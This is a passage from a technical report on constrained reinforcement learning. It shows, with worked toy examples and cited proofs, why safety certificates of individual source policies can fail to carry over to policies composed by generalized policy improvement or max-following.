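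Feng and colleagues don't run the mixed policy either. They use it to estimate how heavily to weigh the constraint, and the robot then chooses actions by applying a GPI rule to the combined score. The averaging argument therefore doesn't apply to the policy the robot follows.

### Where the extra cost comes from

The difference in cost between the composite and a source policy has an exact formula. Define the cost advantage of action $a$ in state $s$, relative to source $i$, as

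$$A_i(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,E[C_i(S')]-C_i(s).$$

This is the extra cost of taking $a$ once and then following source $i$, compared with following source $i$ from the outset. For any policy $\pi$,

$$C^\pi(s_0)-C_i(s_0)=\sum_{s,a}\rho^\pi(s,a)\,A_i(s,a).$$

The visits in this sum are those of the new policy, $\pi$. Kakade and Langford (2002) prove this identity for reward in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, and it is now called the performance-difference lemma. Their version has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because it uses the proportions of visits, which add up to 1, instead of visit counts. Later work on safe reinforcement learning, such as *CSPO* (2026), also applies the lemma to each safety cost. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) gives a version for episodes of fixed length that uses visit counts.

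To prove it, follow the path of $\pi$ and add up the discounted advantages:

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big[c(S_t,A_t)+\gamma\,C_i(S_{t+1})-C_i(S_t)\big].$$

After discounting, the term $\gamma\,C_i(S_{t+1})$ from each step cancels the term $-C_i(S_{t+1})$ from the next. Only the costs along the path and $-C_i(s_0)$ remain, and taking the expectation gives the identity.

In the loop, source 1 has a cost-to-go of 1 from A and 0 from B. The composite takes the same action as source 1 at A, so its advantage there is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. At B, source 1 would stop but the composite moves on, so the advantage is 1 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 1.9. The composite visits B 4.74 times, so the extra cost is 4.74 × 1.9 = 9 and the total is 1 + 9 = 10. Starting from source 2 gives the same total, because its cost from A is 0 and the composite's 5.26 visits to A, with an advantage of 1.9 each, add 10.

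An engineer who has only watched source 1 would calculate the extra cost from its 0.9 visits to B instead of the composite's 4.74, and get 1.71, for a total of 2.71. That 1.71 is the effect of acting differently at B as often as source 1 gets there. The other 7.29 of the extra cost comes from the additional visits the composite makes because it keeps going back to B. In the crossing, every policy passes M once, so using source 1's visits gives the right total, 2 + 1 × 2 = 4.

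Kakade and Langford call this problem a "measure mismatch". The old policy's visits give a nearly correct cost estimate after a small change in the policy, but may not after a large one. In the loop, suppose the robot goes from A, as source 1 does, and also goes from B with probability $\varepsilon$. The estimate from source 1's visits, $1+1.71\varepsilon$, is close to the true cost, $(1+0.9\varepsilon)/(1-0.81\varepsilon)$, only when $\varepsilon$ is small.

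| Probability of going from B | Estimate from source 1's visits | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 2.44 |
| 1 (the composite) | 2.71 | 10 |

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, build a training method on the estimate from old visits. They bound its error with a penalty that grows with the difference between the old and new policies' action probabilities, and they limit that difference at every update. GPI has no such limit on how much it changes in one step. Applied to source 1 and the composite, their bound is

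$$1+0.9\left(1.9+\frac{2\times 0.9\times 1.9}{0.1}\right)\approx 33.5 .$$

This is a valid upper bound on the true cost of 10, but it is useless because a trip costs 1 and no policy in the loop can cost more than 10 in total.

### The worst case

A simpler bound needs no visit counts. Suppose every source policy has a cost-to-go of at most $d$ from every state, and the composite always takes an action that some source policy takes in the current state. If that is source $i$'s action, the cost of this step is the first term of $C_i(s)$. The later terms are not negative, so the step costs at most $C_i(s)\le d$. Adding up the steps gives

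$$C^\pi(s_0)\le d+\gamma d+\gamma^2 d+\dots=\frac{d}{1-\gamma},$$

or $Hd$ for an episode of $H$ steps without discounting.

The loop attains the first bound, with 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The longer version of the crossing attains the second, since ten stretches with a limit of 2 produce a cost of 20. So neither bound can be improved without further assumptions.

A higher limit makes the source policies' compliance less informative about the composite. If the limit in the loop were 5, both source policies would stay well within it from every state, but the composite would still have a cost of 10, the highest possible for any policy. Once the limit is at least as large as the cost of a single hazardous step, having every source policy stay within it from every state doesn't lower the composite's worst-case cost.

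Max-following and Zhao and Li's whole-team rule both satisfy the assumption about actions, but GPI need not. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) points out that this freedom can make the range of possible composites much larger than if the agent could only call the source policies in turn. In the single decision with actions a, b and c, both source policies have a cost of 0, so the bound would be 0, but GPI takes c at a cost of 1. For GPI, $d$ in the bound must be replaced by the largest cost of any available action, including actions no source policy takes.

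## Which safety certificates fail to carry over, and at what step of the proof?

The reward theorem has no counterpart for cost, and an attempt to prove one breaks down at a single line. Write $C_i(s,a)$ for the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following source $i$, and let $C_{\min}(s,a)=\min_i C_i(s,a)$. Suppose we want to show that the composite costs no more than the cheapest source policy. Most of the proof by Barreto and colleagues carries over. The Bellman operator for cost also preserves order, repeated application still converges to the composite's true cost, and a minimum over policies is at most the value for any one of them. The one remaining line would have to be

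$$C_{\min}(s',\pi(s'))\;\le\;C_{\min}(s',\pi_i(s')).$$

The matching line for reward holds because the composite picks the action that maximises $Q_{\max}$. The line for cost is unjustified because the composite doesn't pick the action that minimises $C_{\min}$. At the midpoint of the crossing, the composite drives fast at a cost of 2, while source 1 would drive slowly at no cost, so the line becomes 2 ≤ 0, which is false.

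The proof of a weaker guarantee fails at the same step. In the loop, leaving A and then following source 2 costs 1.9, although neither source policy costs more than 1 from any state. Choosing actions greedily sets a lower bound on the reward score but gives no information about the cost of the chosen action.

Any bound on the composite's cost must therefore come from the source policies' certificates. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) review seven common ways to write a safety constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Some limit the average total cost, some the probability of failure, and some the cost of each step. The examples and calculations below were worked out for this report unless a source is named.

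### Expected cost from the start

The weakest certificate in common use limits the expected total cost from the starting state. Feng and colleagues use this limit, and Wachi and colleagues count it among the most popular formulations.

A robot passes a store and then comes to a fork. At the store it can collect solvent for a reward of 2 or walk past for a reward of 0. At the fork it can leave by the yard for a reward of 1 or cross the furnace room for a reward of 3. Carrying solvent through the furnace room has a safety cost of 1, every other step has a safety cost of 0, and the cost limit is 0. The episode ends after two steps, and the discount factor is 1.

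Source 1 collects the solvent and leaves by the yard. Source 2 walks past the store and crosses the furnace room. Each earns 3 at no cost, so each has a valid certificate from the store. The GPI scores are:

| State and action | Score, source 1 | Score, source 2 | GPI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store, collect | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 5 |
| Store, walk past | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 |
| Fork with solvent, yard | 1 | 1 | 1 |
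| Fork with solvent, furnace room | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The composite policy collects the solvent and carries it through the furnace room. It earns a reward of 5 and incurs a cost of 1, a cost that neither source policy incurs.

Source 2 never carries solvent, but it still has a rule for states with solvent, because a policy assigns an action to every state. A neural network likewise returns an action for any input, including inputs absent from training. Source 2's rule at the fork is to cross the furnace room, with or without solvent. The certificate covers source 2 from the store, where its expected cost is 0, but a proof about the composite would need source 2's cost-to-go at the fork with solvent, which is 1.

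The outcome of max-following depends on how the robot breaks a tie here, as it did in the crossing. Both source policies have value 3 at the store, and the robot collects the solvent only if it chooses source 1.

The limit on expected cost in this example is 0, so a policy that meets it from the start never takes a hazardous step in any state it can reach. The composite is unsafe because source 1 takes the robot to a state that source 2 could not have reached, not because small permitted costs add up.

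Many certificates are even weaker because they average over a distribution of starting states. Suppose 1% of journeys start at the fork with solvent, the rest start at the store, and the limit on average cost is 0.05. Source 2 has an average cost of 0.01 and passes. The composite takes solvent through the furnace room on every journey, so its average cost is 1.

### A limit from every state

A stricter certificate requires the cost-to-go to stay within the limit from every state, including those the policy never reaches. Source 2 fails at the fork with solvent, so the designer would learn of the problem before building the composite. In the loop, both source policies pass with a limit of 1, but their composite still has a cost of 10.

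To see where the proof fails, suppose the composite always takes some source policy's action, and let $i_t$ be the source policy it follows at step $t$. The cost of that step is $C_{i_t}(S_t)$ minus the discounted cost-to-go of the same source policy from the next state. Adding up the steps gives

$$C^\pi(s_0)=C_{i_0}(s_0)+\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^t\,E\big[C_{i_t}(S_t)-C_{i_{t-1}}(S_t)\big].$$

A term in the sum is zero unless the robot switches policies at that step. When it does switch, the term is the new policy's cost-to-go minus the old policy's cost-to-go from the same state. For the certificate to carry over directly, these differences would have to be at most zero. But the certificate only bounds each cost-to-go by $d$, so a switch can add as much as $d$. A composite that switches at most $m$ times can therefore have a total cost of up to $(m+1)d$.

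In the loop, source 1 would stop at B and spend nothing more, while source 2 is about to spend 1. The robot switches to source 2 and in effect receives a new allowance of 1. The same happens when it returns to A and at every depot after that.

The guarantee still fails to carry over if the total cost must stay within the limit with probability 1 rather than in expectation, a requirement that Wachi and colleagues list as a separate formulation. The loop and the crossing are deterministic, so the source policies always meet this requirement and the composite violates it in every episode.

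### A small probability of failure

In robotics, the natural requirement is often a limit on the probability that anything goes wrong during an episode. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot whose probability of hitting an obstacle must stay below a set level, and note that this is not equivalent to limiting expected cost.

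If every hazardous step has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, the probability of failure is at most the expected total cost. A cost limit of 0.01 therefore ensures a failure probability of at most 1%, but a policy can fail less than 1% of the time and still exceed the cost limit. For example, a robot that enters a hazardous area in one episode out of 200 and stays for ten steps each time has a failure probability of 0.5% but an expected cost of 0.05.

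Suppose that each trip between the depots in the loop carries an independent 1% chance of a collision, and that the robot continues after a collision, so the GPI scores don't change. Each source policy makes at most one trip from any state, so its failure probability is at most 1% from every state. The composite keeps going. Its chance of at least one collision in 100 trips is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63,$$

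and it passes 50% on the 69th trip.

The proof fails at the switch again. After a robot makes one trip safely, the next source policy is certified to fail with probability at most 1% from the current state, but that risk is in addition to the risk the robot has already taken. If the composite takes only source actions and switches at most $m$ times, each stretch under one source policy succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the certified failure probability. The best provable upper bound on the composite's failure probability is then $1-(1-\delta)^{m+1}$. The composite switches 99 times over its 100 trips and reaches this bound exactly.

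Bounds of this kind also weaken with time when an engineer modifies a single policy. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) note in *SAFEADAPT* that the bound from an earlier method, SPoRt, grows with episode length and eventually becomes vacuous. SPoRt starts from one policy with a known failure probability and limits how much more likely the new policy can make each action. If each action can become at most 1.05 times as likely, a path of 100 steps can become about 131 times as likely, which turns a failure probability of 1% into a bound of 131%. The problem is worse for a deterministic composite, because no finite ratio covers an action that the source policy never takes.

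### A separate safe set for each policy

A policy's safe set is a set of states in which its actions incur no cost and never lead out of the set. Control engineers call such a set invariant. A robot that starts in the set and follows the policy stays there indefinitely, which is a much stronger property than a small expected cost.

In the solvent example, source 1's safe set contains every state, and source 2's contains every state except the fork with solvent. The store is in both sets, so either policy would be safe if followed alone from there. But when source 1 collects the solvent, it takes the robot out of source 2's safe set, and source 2 then takes over. The safety proof for one policy is an induction in which each step starts and ends in that policy's safe set. After a switch, the next step has to start in the new policy's safe set, and the old policy's certificate doesn't guarantee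 that.

Engineers meet the same problem when they switch between controllers. *Forward Invariant Cuts to Simplify Proofs of Safety* (2015) calls it well known that switching between two stable linear systems can make the combined system unstable. For example, suppose the state is a pair of numbers $(x,y)$, which is safe if both lie between −2 and 2. One policy moves $(x,y)$ to $(2y,0)$ and another moves it to $(0,2x)$. Either policy, used alone, brings every state to $(0,0)$ within two steps.

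The first policy has a safe set in which $x$ lies between −2 and 2 and $y$ between −1 and 1. The second policy's safe set has the two ranges swapped. From $(0,1)$, which is in both sets, the first policy moves to $(2,0)$, which is in its own set but outside the second policy's. If the second policy then takes over, it moves the state to $(0,4)$, which is outside both sets.

Separate sets can work if a fixed rule limits the order of the switches. *Invariance in Constrained Switching Systems* (Athanasopoulos, Smpoukis and Jungers, 2017) gives an example in which each step multiplies a number by either −2 or 0.25, and −2 cannot be used twice in a row. The number stays within ±0.5 whenever both multipliers are allowed, and within ±1 just after a multiplication by −2. No single range works for both situations, because a number that can always be doubled eventually leaves any range. GPI does not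 limit the order of switches, since it selects whatever scores best at the current state.

### A shared safe set

Suppose instead that there is one set $K$ of states in which every source policy's action has zero cost and keeps the robot in $K$ with certainty. If the robot starts in $K$ and always takes some source policy's action, then by induction every step has zero cost and ends in $K$. The total cost is therefore 0, however often the robot switches policies and for whatever reason. The certificate carries over because the induction doesn't depend on which policy chooses each action.

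If the environment has finitely many states and the designer knows where each action can lead, the designer can find the largest shared safe set by elimination. The designer starts with the states where no source policy's action has a cost, then removes any state from which some source policy might leave the remaining set, and repeats the removal until nothing changes. In the solvent example, the designer excludes the fork with solvent at the start because source 2's action there has a cost, then removes the store because source 1 leads from it to that fork. Only the fork without solvent and the end of the episode remain, so the designer can't certify a composite that starts at the store.

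When the requirement is zero cost, no test that covers every way of switching between the source policies can be more lenient than this one. From any state that the procedure removes, some chain of source actions leads to a hazardous step with positive probability. The shortest such chain doesn't visit a state twice, so a rule that picks one source policy per state can follow it. But the test may be too strict for a particular composite, which might never make the dangerous switch.

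The set must be safe under every source policy's action, a stronger condition than some definitions of invariance for switched systems. *Discrete-time MPC for switched systems with applications to biomedical problems* (2020) requires only that in each state at least one available mode keep the system inside the set. One of its examples is a set that none of three modes preserves when used alone. The weaker condition is enough for a controller designed to stay inside the set, but GPI chooses for reward and may well choose a source policy whose action leaves it.

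A shared safe set suits requirements that something must never happen. It can't by itself show that a policy stays within a positive budget for hazardous steps, since it allows no hazardous steps. In the loop, the largest shared safe set contains only the final state.

### Restricting GPI to source actions

Unrestricted GPI can leave a shared safe set by taking an action that no source policy takes, as in the earlier choice between a, b and c. The obvious correction is to let it choose only among the actions that the source policies would take in the current state:

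$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_{a\in\{\pi_1(s),\dots,\pi_n(s)\}}\;\max_i Q_i(s,a).$$

This keeps the guarantee on reward. The original proof compares the composite's action only with $\pi_i(s')$. Since $\pi_i(s')$ is still permitted, the composite's choice still scores at least as high, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

The restriction loses some of the gains, lowering the return from 4.5 to 2 in the earlier example with actions left, middle and right.

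Restricted GPI still differs from max-following because it can score source 1's action on the assumption that the robot will then follow source 2, whereas max-following scores each source policy by what happens if the robot keeps following it. In the solvent example, restricted GPI gives collecting a score of 5 and has no tie to break, so it makes the same mistake as unrestricted GPI. Restricting the actions helps only when the source policies already share a safe set.

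Zhao and Li use induction on the number of steps remaining to prove the reward guarantee for their whole-team version of max-following. Their proof assumes that the policy with the highest long-run value also has the highest value over every shorter horizon. This can be false, because a policy that earns 10 tomorrow may have the higher long-run value but earn less today than a policy that earns 1 today. The theorem is still correct, because the Bellman-operator proof for max-following covers it.

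Some implementations already restrict GPI because searching every action at each step is infeasible, as it is for a robot arm with continuous motor commands. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control with Successor Feature-Based Concurrent Composition* (2023) instead samples candidate actions from the source policies and takes the one with the highest score. If the source policies are random, a shared safe set has to allow for every action they might sample. A policy that adds unbounded Gaussian noise to its commands might sample any action, so the restriction rules out nothing for that policy.

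Anisimov and colleagues use a certificate that would carry over in a similar way, although they study adapting one policy rather than composing several. An engineer labels an action unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. A policy counts as safe if it would not take an action labeled unsafe in any state. If all the source policies meet this definition, so does a composite that takes one of their actions in each state. But if every action in some state is unsafe, no policy can meet the definition, even if no policy would ever reach that state.

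A limit on the cost of each step carries over to the composite, as these labels do. If every source policy's action is within the limit in every state, the composite's action is too. The total cost can still grow without bound, since a robot that incurs a cost of 2 on every step never exceeds a limit of 2 per step.

### Test results

Engineers often have no proof and rely on test runs, or rollouts, of each source policy. Suppose a policy runs for 299 episodes without a failure. If its true failure probability were above 1%, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so the record is good evidence about that policy from the starting states tested.

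In the solvent example, the engineer could run each source policy a million times from the store and never see solvent in the furnace room, yet the composite takes it there in every episode. Further testing would only make the estimates for the source policies more precise. Reweighting the episodes could not correct the estimates either, because no episode contains the hazardous step.

Test data are more useful when the tests cover every step the composite takes. If the engineer tests both source policies in the loop from both depots, the records include every transition that the composite makes. A simulator built from those records could join the trips together and reveal the cost of 10. The average costs from the same tests would not reveal it, since none of them is above 1.

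Mestres and colleagues define the constraint as an average over episodes generated by the current policy, and their method collects a new batch of episodes for every policy update. GPI changes the policy without running any new episodes. In their method, the required number of episodes per batch grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the permitted error $\epsilon$ requires four times as many.

Hussing and colleagues faced the same problem with reward, because a source policy's value estimates may be poor in states it rarely visits. Their algorithm builds a max-following policy one time step at a time. To choose the source policy for step $h$, it runs the partly built composite for $h$ steps and then estimates each source policy's value from the states reached. Earlier work had to assume that the composite and the source policies visit similar states, but this algorithm does not.

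An engineer could estimate safety costs in the same way. In the solvent example, the robot would collect the solvent as the composite does and then follow source 2 to the end, which would reveal the cost of 1. In the loop, the same procedure would find a cost-to-go of at most 1 for each source policy at each depot. It would test the right states, but the robot would follow a single source policy to the end of each test, so the cost of repeated switching would not appear. Measuring that cost directly requires episodes in which the robot follows the composite to the end.

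The table applies to composites built without further restrictions on switching. "Source actions only" covers max-following and restricted GPI.

| Certificate for each source policy | Source actions only | Unrestricted GPI | Where the argument fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost within a limit from the start | Can fail | Can fail | One source policy leads to a state where another has no certificate |
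| Cost-to-go within a limit from every state | Can fail unless the limit is 0 | Can fail | The new source policy may spend more than the old one had left to spend |
| Failure probability within a limit from every state | Can fail unless the limit is 0 | Can fail | Each switch can add a new risk to the risk already taken |
| A separate safe set for each source policy | Can fail | Can fail | One source policy's action can leave another's safe set |
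| A shared safe set that contains the start | Carries over | Can fail | Unrestricted GPI can take an action that no source policy takes |
| Test episodes of each source policy | Can fail | Can fail | The tests miss the composite's states or its repeated switches |

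## Why is the current state not enough to keep a limit on total cost?

GPI and max-following choose an action from the current state alone, without tracking where the robot has been or how much cost it has accumulated. A basic result about decision processes shows that ignoring this history doesn't worsen the best achievable result when optimizing a single total, such as reward. That result no longer holds once a designer adds a limit on a second total. The numbers for the crossing and the loop in this section are this report's own calculations.

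### The principle of optimality

Bellman's principle of optimality holds that if a plan is best from the start, the rest of it is also best from every state it may reach. If a different continuation from some reachable state $y$ earned more, switching to it at $y$ would increase the later rewards without changing the earlier ones. The new plan would then earn more from the start, which contradicts the assumption that the old plan was best.

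If $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected return from state $s$, the principle gives the equation

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,E[V^*(S')]\big\}.$$

The right-hand side depends on the current state but not on the route to it. A planner can therefore choose the best action for each state separately, and the resulting policy is optimal from every starting state. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2011) calls such a policy "uniformly optimal" and notes that one always exists when there are no constraints. GPI may not find that policy, but its guarantee also relies on the fact that a better continuation from a state improves the total for every route to that state.

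With a limit on cost, the substitution can fail. In the crossing, swapping a fast second stretch into source 1 raises the reward, but the new plan exceeds the limit, so there is no contradiction. Source 1 is a best plan from the start even though a robot starting at M could do better under the same limit.

### Haviv's example

In 1996 Haviv published an example in which the conflict is harder to explain away. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) reproduce and reply to it in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. The agent starts at state $x$. With probability 0.5 it enters chain 1, a group of states it can never leave, and otherwise it arrives at state $y$. There it makes its only decision, between action a, which leads to chain 2, and action b, which leads to chain 3. It can never leave either of these chains. Each chain contains some bad states, and the expected long-run share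 of time in bad states must not exceed 0.125.

| Chain | How the agent gets there | Reward per step | Share of time in bad states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | by chance from $x$ | $0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | action a at $y$ | $10 | at most 0.05 |
| 3 | action b at $y$ | $20 | 0.1 |

(The bound for chain 2 follows because a satisfies the limit.) At $x$, planning to take action b at $y$ gives an expected share of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which is too high, so the agent has to plan on taking a. But if the agent reaches $y$ and solves the problem again from there, b leads to a share of 0.1, which is within the limit, and gives twice the reward. The plan chosen at $x$ no longer looks best at $y$, and Haviv concluded that Bellman's principle fails.

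The agent's cost on its way to $y$ is negligible, because one step does not affect a long-run average. Chain 1, which the agent did not enter, uses up most of the limit. So even a perfect record of the agent's own costs would not show why it should take $a$.

Chong and colleagues reply that the principle requires the remaining decisions to be optimal from the state reached, and that nobody said they had to be optimal for the *same* problem. They prove that if a policy meets certain standard conditions for being best from $x$, it is also best from any state $y$ it may reach, provided that $y$ inherits a modified limit. In Haviv's example the inherited limit $L$ satisfies

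$$0.5\times 0.2+0.5\times L=0.125,$$

so $L=0.05$. In their terms, the agent has "spent" 0.075 of the constraint in going from $x$ to $y$. Under a limit of 0.05, b is out of the question and the original plan is right again.

### Applying the original limit everywhere

A planner could be much more careful than GPI. At every state, it could find the best plan whose cost from there on stays within the original limit, take that plan's first action, and then solve the problem again at the next state.

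In the crossing, let the first fast stretch earn 5.1 so that there is no tie. At the start, the best plan within a limit of 2 is to drive fast and then slowly. At M the planner solves the problem again, still with a limit of 2, and the best plan is now to drive fast. The total cost is 4, the same as GPI's. With ten stretches, each earning slightly more than the next, the planner drives fast on all ten, at a total cost of 20. In the loop, a planner that considers only deterministic plans will plan at A to go once and stop at B, then plan at B to go once and stop at A. It never stops, and the total cost is 10.

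Each of these plans is within the limit when the planner makes it. Using the inherited limits fixes both problems. At M the robot has 2 − 2 = 0 of its limit left and must drive slowly, and at B it has (1 − 1)/0.9 = 0 left and must stop.

The original limit can also be too strict. In *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) describe a rover choosing between two tunnels in a cave, where the expected cost of wheel damage must not exceed 5. In a simplified version, taking tunnel B at once earns 10 at a cost of 5. Taking tunnel A earns 12, but on the way the rover learns whether A is likely to be rocky. If it is, which happens half the time, going through has an expected cost of 8. Otherwise the expected cost is 2. The average is 5, so the best plan from the start is to go through tunnel A whatever the rover learns.

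If the rover replans after seeing signs of rocks, with the limit still at 5, it turns away from tunnel A. This lowers the cost, but it also lowers the expected reward to less than the 10 the rover could have earned by choosing tunnel B at the start. The modified limit that Chong and colleagues would assign to the rocky branch is (5 − 0.5 × 2)/0.5 = 8, which equals the original plan's cost on that branch.

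It isn't clear that a rover should use that allowance. Ho and colleagues call its behaviour "stochastic self-destruction", because the rover knowingly drives into the rocks when a low cost in a branch that did not happen leaves room under the limit. Chong and colleagues have a similar worry about their own result. In one of their examples, a person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time and has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of winning the lottery. The plan for not winning leaves a little of the limit unused. Dividing that slack by $\varepsilon$ raises the winner's limit to $0.3+0.1(1/\varepsilon-1)$. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ this is 2.2, or 220% of the time, so the winner can squander everything and still meet the limit.

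Haviv preferred a limit that holds in every run, not just on average, but his example then has no solution, because chain 1 breaks the limit half the time whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues suggest constraining only what the later decision controls. This leaves chain 1 out and applies the limit to chains 2 and 3 separately, which makes b the best action from both $x$ and $y$.

This advice deals with branches the agent did not take, not with costs it has already incurred on its own path. The crossing involves no chance, and the cost of 2 that the robot incurs before M counts toward the total however the designer words the limit. To keep the total within a limit, a rule must account for that 2, either through a running record of the remaining budget or through a plan that fixed the later action in advance.

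### One budget, several states

Costs do not have to build up over time for this problem to arise. Dolgov and Durfee study resources that an agent buys once and can then use as often as it likes. A delivery company can buy a truck for 2, a forklift for 3 and the services of a mechanic for 4, and its budget is 8, so it can afford any two of the three. Delivering appliances pays better than delivering furniture, but it needs a forklift and wears out the truck. Servicing a worn truck needs only the truck itself, while repairing a broken one needs the mechanic. The best plan depends on the truck's condition at the start:

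| Truck's condition | Plan if it starts sound | Plan if it starts broken |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | deliver appliances | deliver furniture |
| Worn | service it | do nothing (never arises) |
| Broken | do nothing (never arises) | repair it |
| Purchases | truck and forklift, 5 | truck and mechanic, 6 |

We can apply max-following with the two plans as source policies (own working). With a sound truck, the first plan has the higher value, because it is the best possible plan when there is no limit on cost. It also has the higher value with a worn truck, because the second plan does nothing. With a broken truck, the second plan has the higher value, because the first does nothing. The composite therefore repairs a broken truck, delivers appliances with it and services it when it wears. Starting from a broken truck, it makes all three purchases at a total cost of 9, which exceeds the limit even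 though each source policy stays within it.

Dolgov and Durfee write that "optimal actions for different states cannot be chosen independently". For example, whether the company should deliver appliances with a sound truck depends on whether it has already paid for a mechanic, which can't be determined from the truck's condition. They add that a planner can choose each state's action independently again by making the agent's resources part of the state, but the number of states then grows exponentially with the number of resources. Three items that the company either has or lacks give 8 combinations, and twenty give more than a million.

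### The same state, different starting points

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an even smaller example, with only two states. In Left, the agent can stay, for a reward and safety score of 0, or move to Right, for a reward of 1 and a safety score of −1. In Right, every action earns a reward of 1 and a safety score of +1, and the agent remains there. The expected total safety score must not be negative.

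Take a discount factor of 0, so that only the first step counts. Every move out of Left must then be offset by an episode that begins in Right. If a share $\rho$ of episodes begin in Left, with $\rho$ at least one half, the best policy stays in Left with probability

$$p=\frac{2\rho-1}{\rho}.$$

When half the episodes begin in Left, the agent can always move. When three quarters do, it has to stay with probability 2/3. It then moves in a quarter of all episodes, and the quarter that begin in Right exactly offset these. When every episode begins in Left, it can never move. A positive discount factor changes the numbers, but the best policy still depends on how often episodes begin in Left. For example, with a discount factor of 1/4 and seven ninths of episodes beginning in Left, the best policy stays with probability 1/2.

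So no single policy is best for every mix of starting states. However much the agent knows about Left, it also needs to know how often episodes begin elsewhere to decide how to act there. A source policy trained on an even mix of starting states always moves out of Left and exactly meets the requirement. But it might be reused from a library for episodes that all begin in Left, where the same behaviour gives a safety score of −1 every time.

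### How many times, as well as where

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* gives an earlier counterexample, in which a robot must be able to get home. A policy is safe at level 0.8 if, when an operator recalls the robot at a random time, the robot can still return with probability at least 0.8. Two policies begin with action a in the starting state. One then continues with a, b, a, b and so on, and is safe at level 0.8. The other then repeats action c and is certain to end in a trap.

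A designer therefore can't separate the two policies by labelling the first action, or a state that both visit, as unsafe. Whether a policy is safe depends partly on how many times the robot visits each state.

In a simple example (own working), an action has a 10% chance of trapping the robot and otherwise returns it to the same state. The probability that the robot is still free is 0.9 after one use, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three. If this probability must stay at or above 0.8, the robot can use the action twice but not three times. A deterministic rule that depends only on the state has to use the action on every visit or on none, because the state is the same each time.

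### Switching that takes the constraint into account

The best policy sometimes has to switch, so switching is not itself the problem. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* deals with tasks written in co-safe linear temporal logic, a formal language for goals such as "visit A, then B" that an agent can complete in a finite number of steps. The planner maximises the probability of completing one goal, subject to a minimum probability of completing another.

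In the paper's first example, the agent should reach a target as often as possible and must visit a checkpoint in at least 90% of episodes. Half of the episodes begin in a state where the agent can either try for the checkpoint or go to the target, from which it can't come back. Each try has a 10% chance of success, and the agent returns to the same state whether or not it succeeds. The right policy is to keep trying until the agent has visited the checkpoint, and then go to the target. This policy achieves both goals with certainty, but it takes different actions in the same state depending on whether the agent has already visited the checkpoint.

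The other half begin in a state where the agent must permanently choose either the target or the checkpoint. It chooses the target with probability 0.2 and the checkpoint with probability 0.8. Overall, it visits the checkpoint with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, as required, and reaches the target with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. No policy that uses only the current state and the time does as well.

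The paper proves that three policies and one switch are always enough to complete each goal with at least as high a probability as any given policy does. The agent begins with a mixed policy that balances the two goals. When it completes one of them, it switches permanently to a policy that pursues only the other. The proof uses the fact that a completed goal stays completed. After the switch, no constraint remains to conflict with the other goal, so choosing state by state is harmless again. If the planner adds the agent's progress on both goals to the state, the switching policy depends only on the current (enlarged) state.

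A linear program finds the mixed policy, accounting for the value of each possible switch and applying the constraint to the whole journey. In the paper's test on a 4-by-5 grid, the mixed policy chose at random in only one cell, and only the odds in that cell changed as the required probability rose. The requirement had no effect up to about 0.21 because the policy that ignored it already met it, and no policy could meet it beyond 0.64.

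The theorem concerns the probability of reaching goals, and it doesn't carry over directly to a limit on total cost, because a robot that is under the limit can still exceed it at any later step, while a goal stays reached. But planned switching can also be optimal under a cost limit. In the crossing, suppose the limit is 3 and the robot follows source 1 to M, then switches to source 2 with probability 0.5. Its expected cost is 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 and its expected reward is 5 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 8, the most that any policy can earn within that limit. GPI makes the same switch with probability 1, because the scores it compares at M leave out both the cost of reaching M and the limit.

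## Does it help to put the safety cost into the score being improved?

GPI improves whatever quantity it scores, so an obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for safety cost from the score. The designer chooses a penalty $\lambda>0$ per unit of safety cost, and at each state the agent compares $Q_i(s,a)-\lambda C_i(s,a)$ instead of $Q_i(s,a)$. This is GPI applied to the reward $r-\lambda c$. If the safety cost is among the features, the agent can compute both terms from the stored successor features. The calculations for the loop, the crossing and the other small examples are this report's own.

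### What the penalty guarantees

The theorem of Barreto and colleagues holds for any reward, including $r-\lambda c$. From every state, and for every source policy $i$, the composite therefore satisfies

$$V^\pi(s)-\lambda C^\pi(s)\;\ge\;V_i(s)-\lambda C_i(s).$$

Rearranging gives a bound on the composite's cost:

$$C^\pi(s)\;\le\;C_i(s)+\frac{V^\pi(s)-V_i(s)}{\lambda}.$$

The composite can have a higher cost than a source policy only if it also earns more reward, with at least $\lambda$ extra units of reward for each extra unit of cost. Ordinary GPI sets $\lambda=0$, which leaves the extra cost unbounded. With $\lambda>0$, the composite is no longer guaranteed to earn at least as much reward as each source policy, but any shortfall is at most $\lambda$ times the reduction in cost.

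The same inequality holds for max-following if it ranks the source policies by $V_i-\lambda C_i$. Zhao and Li's theorem for their whole-team version covers any weighting of the features, including a negative weight on a hazard.

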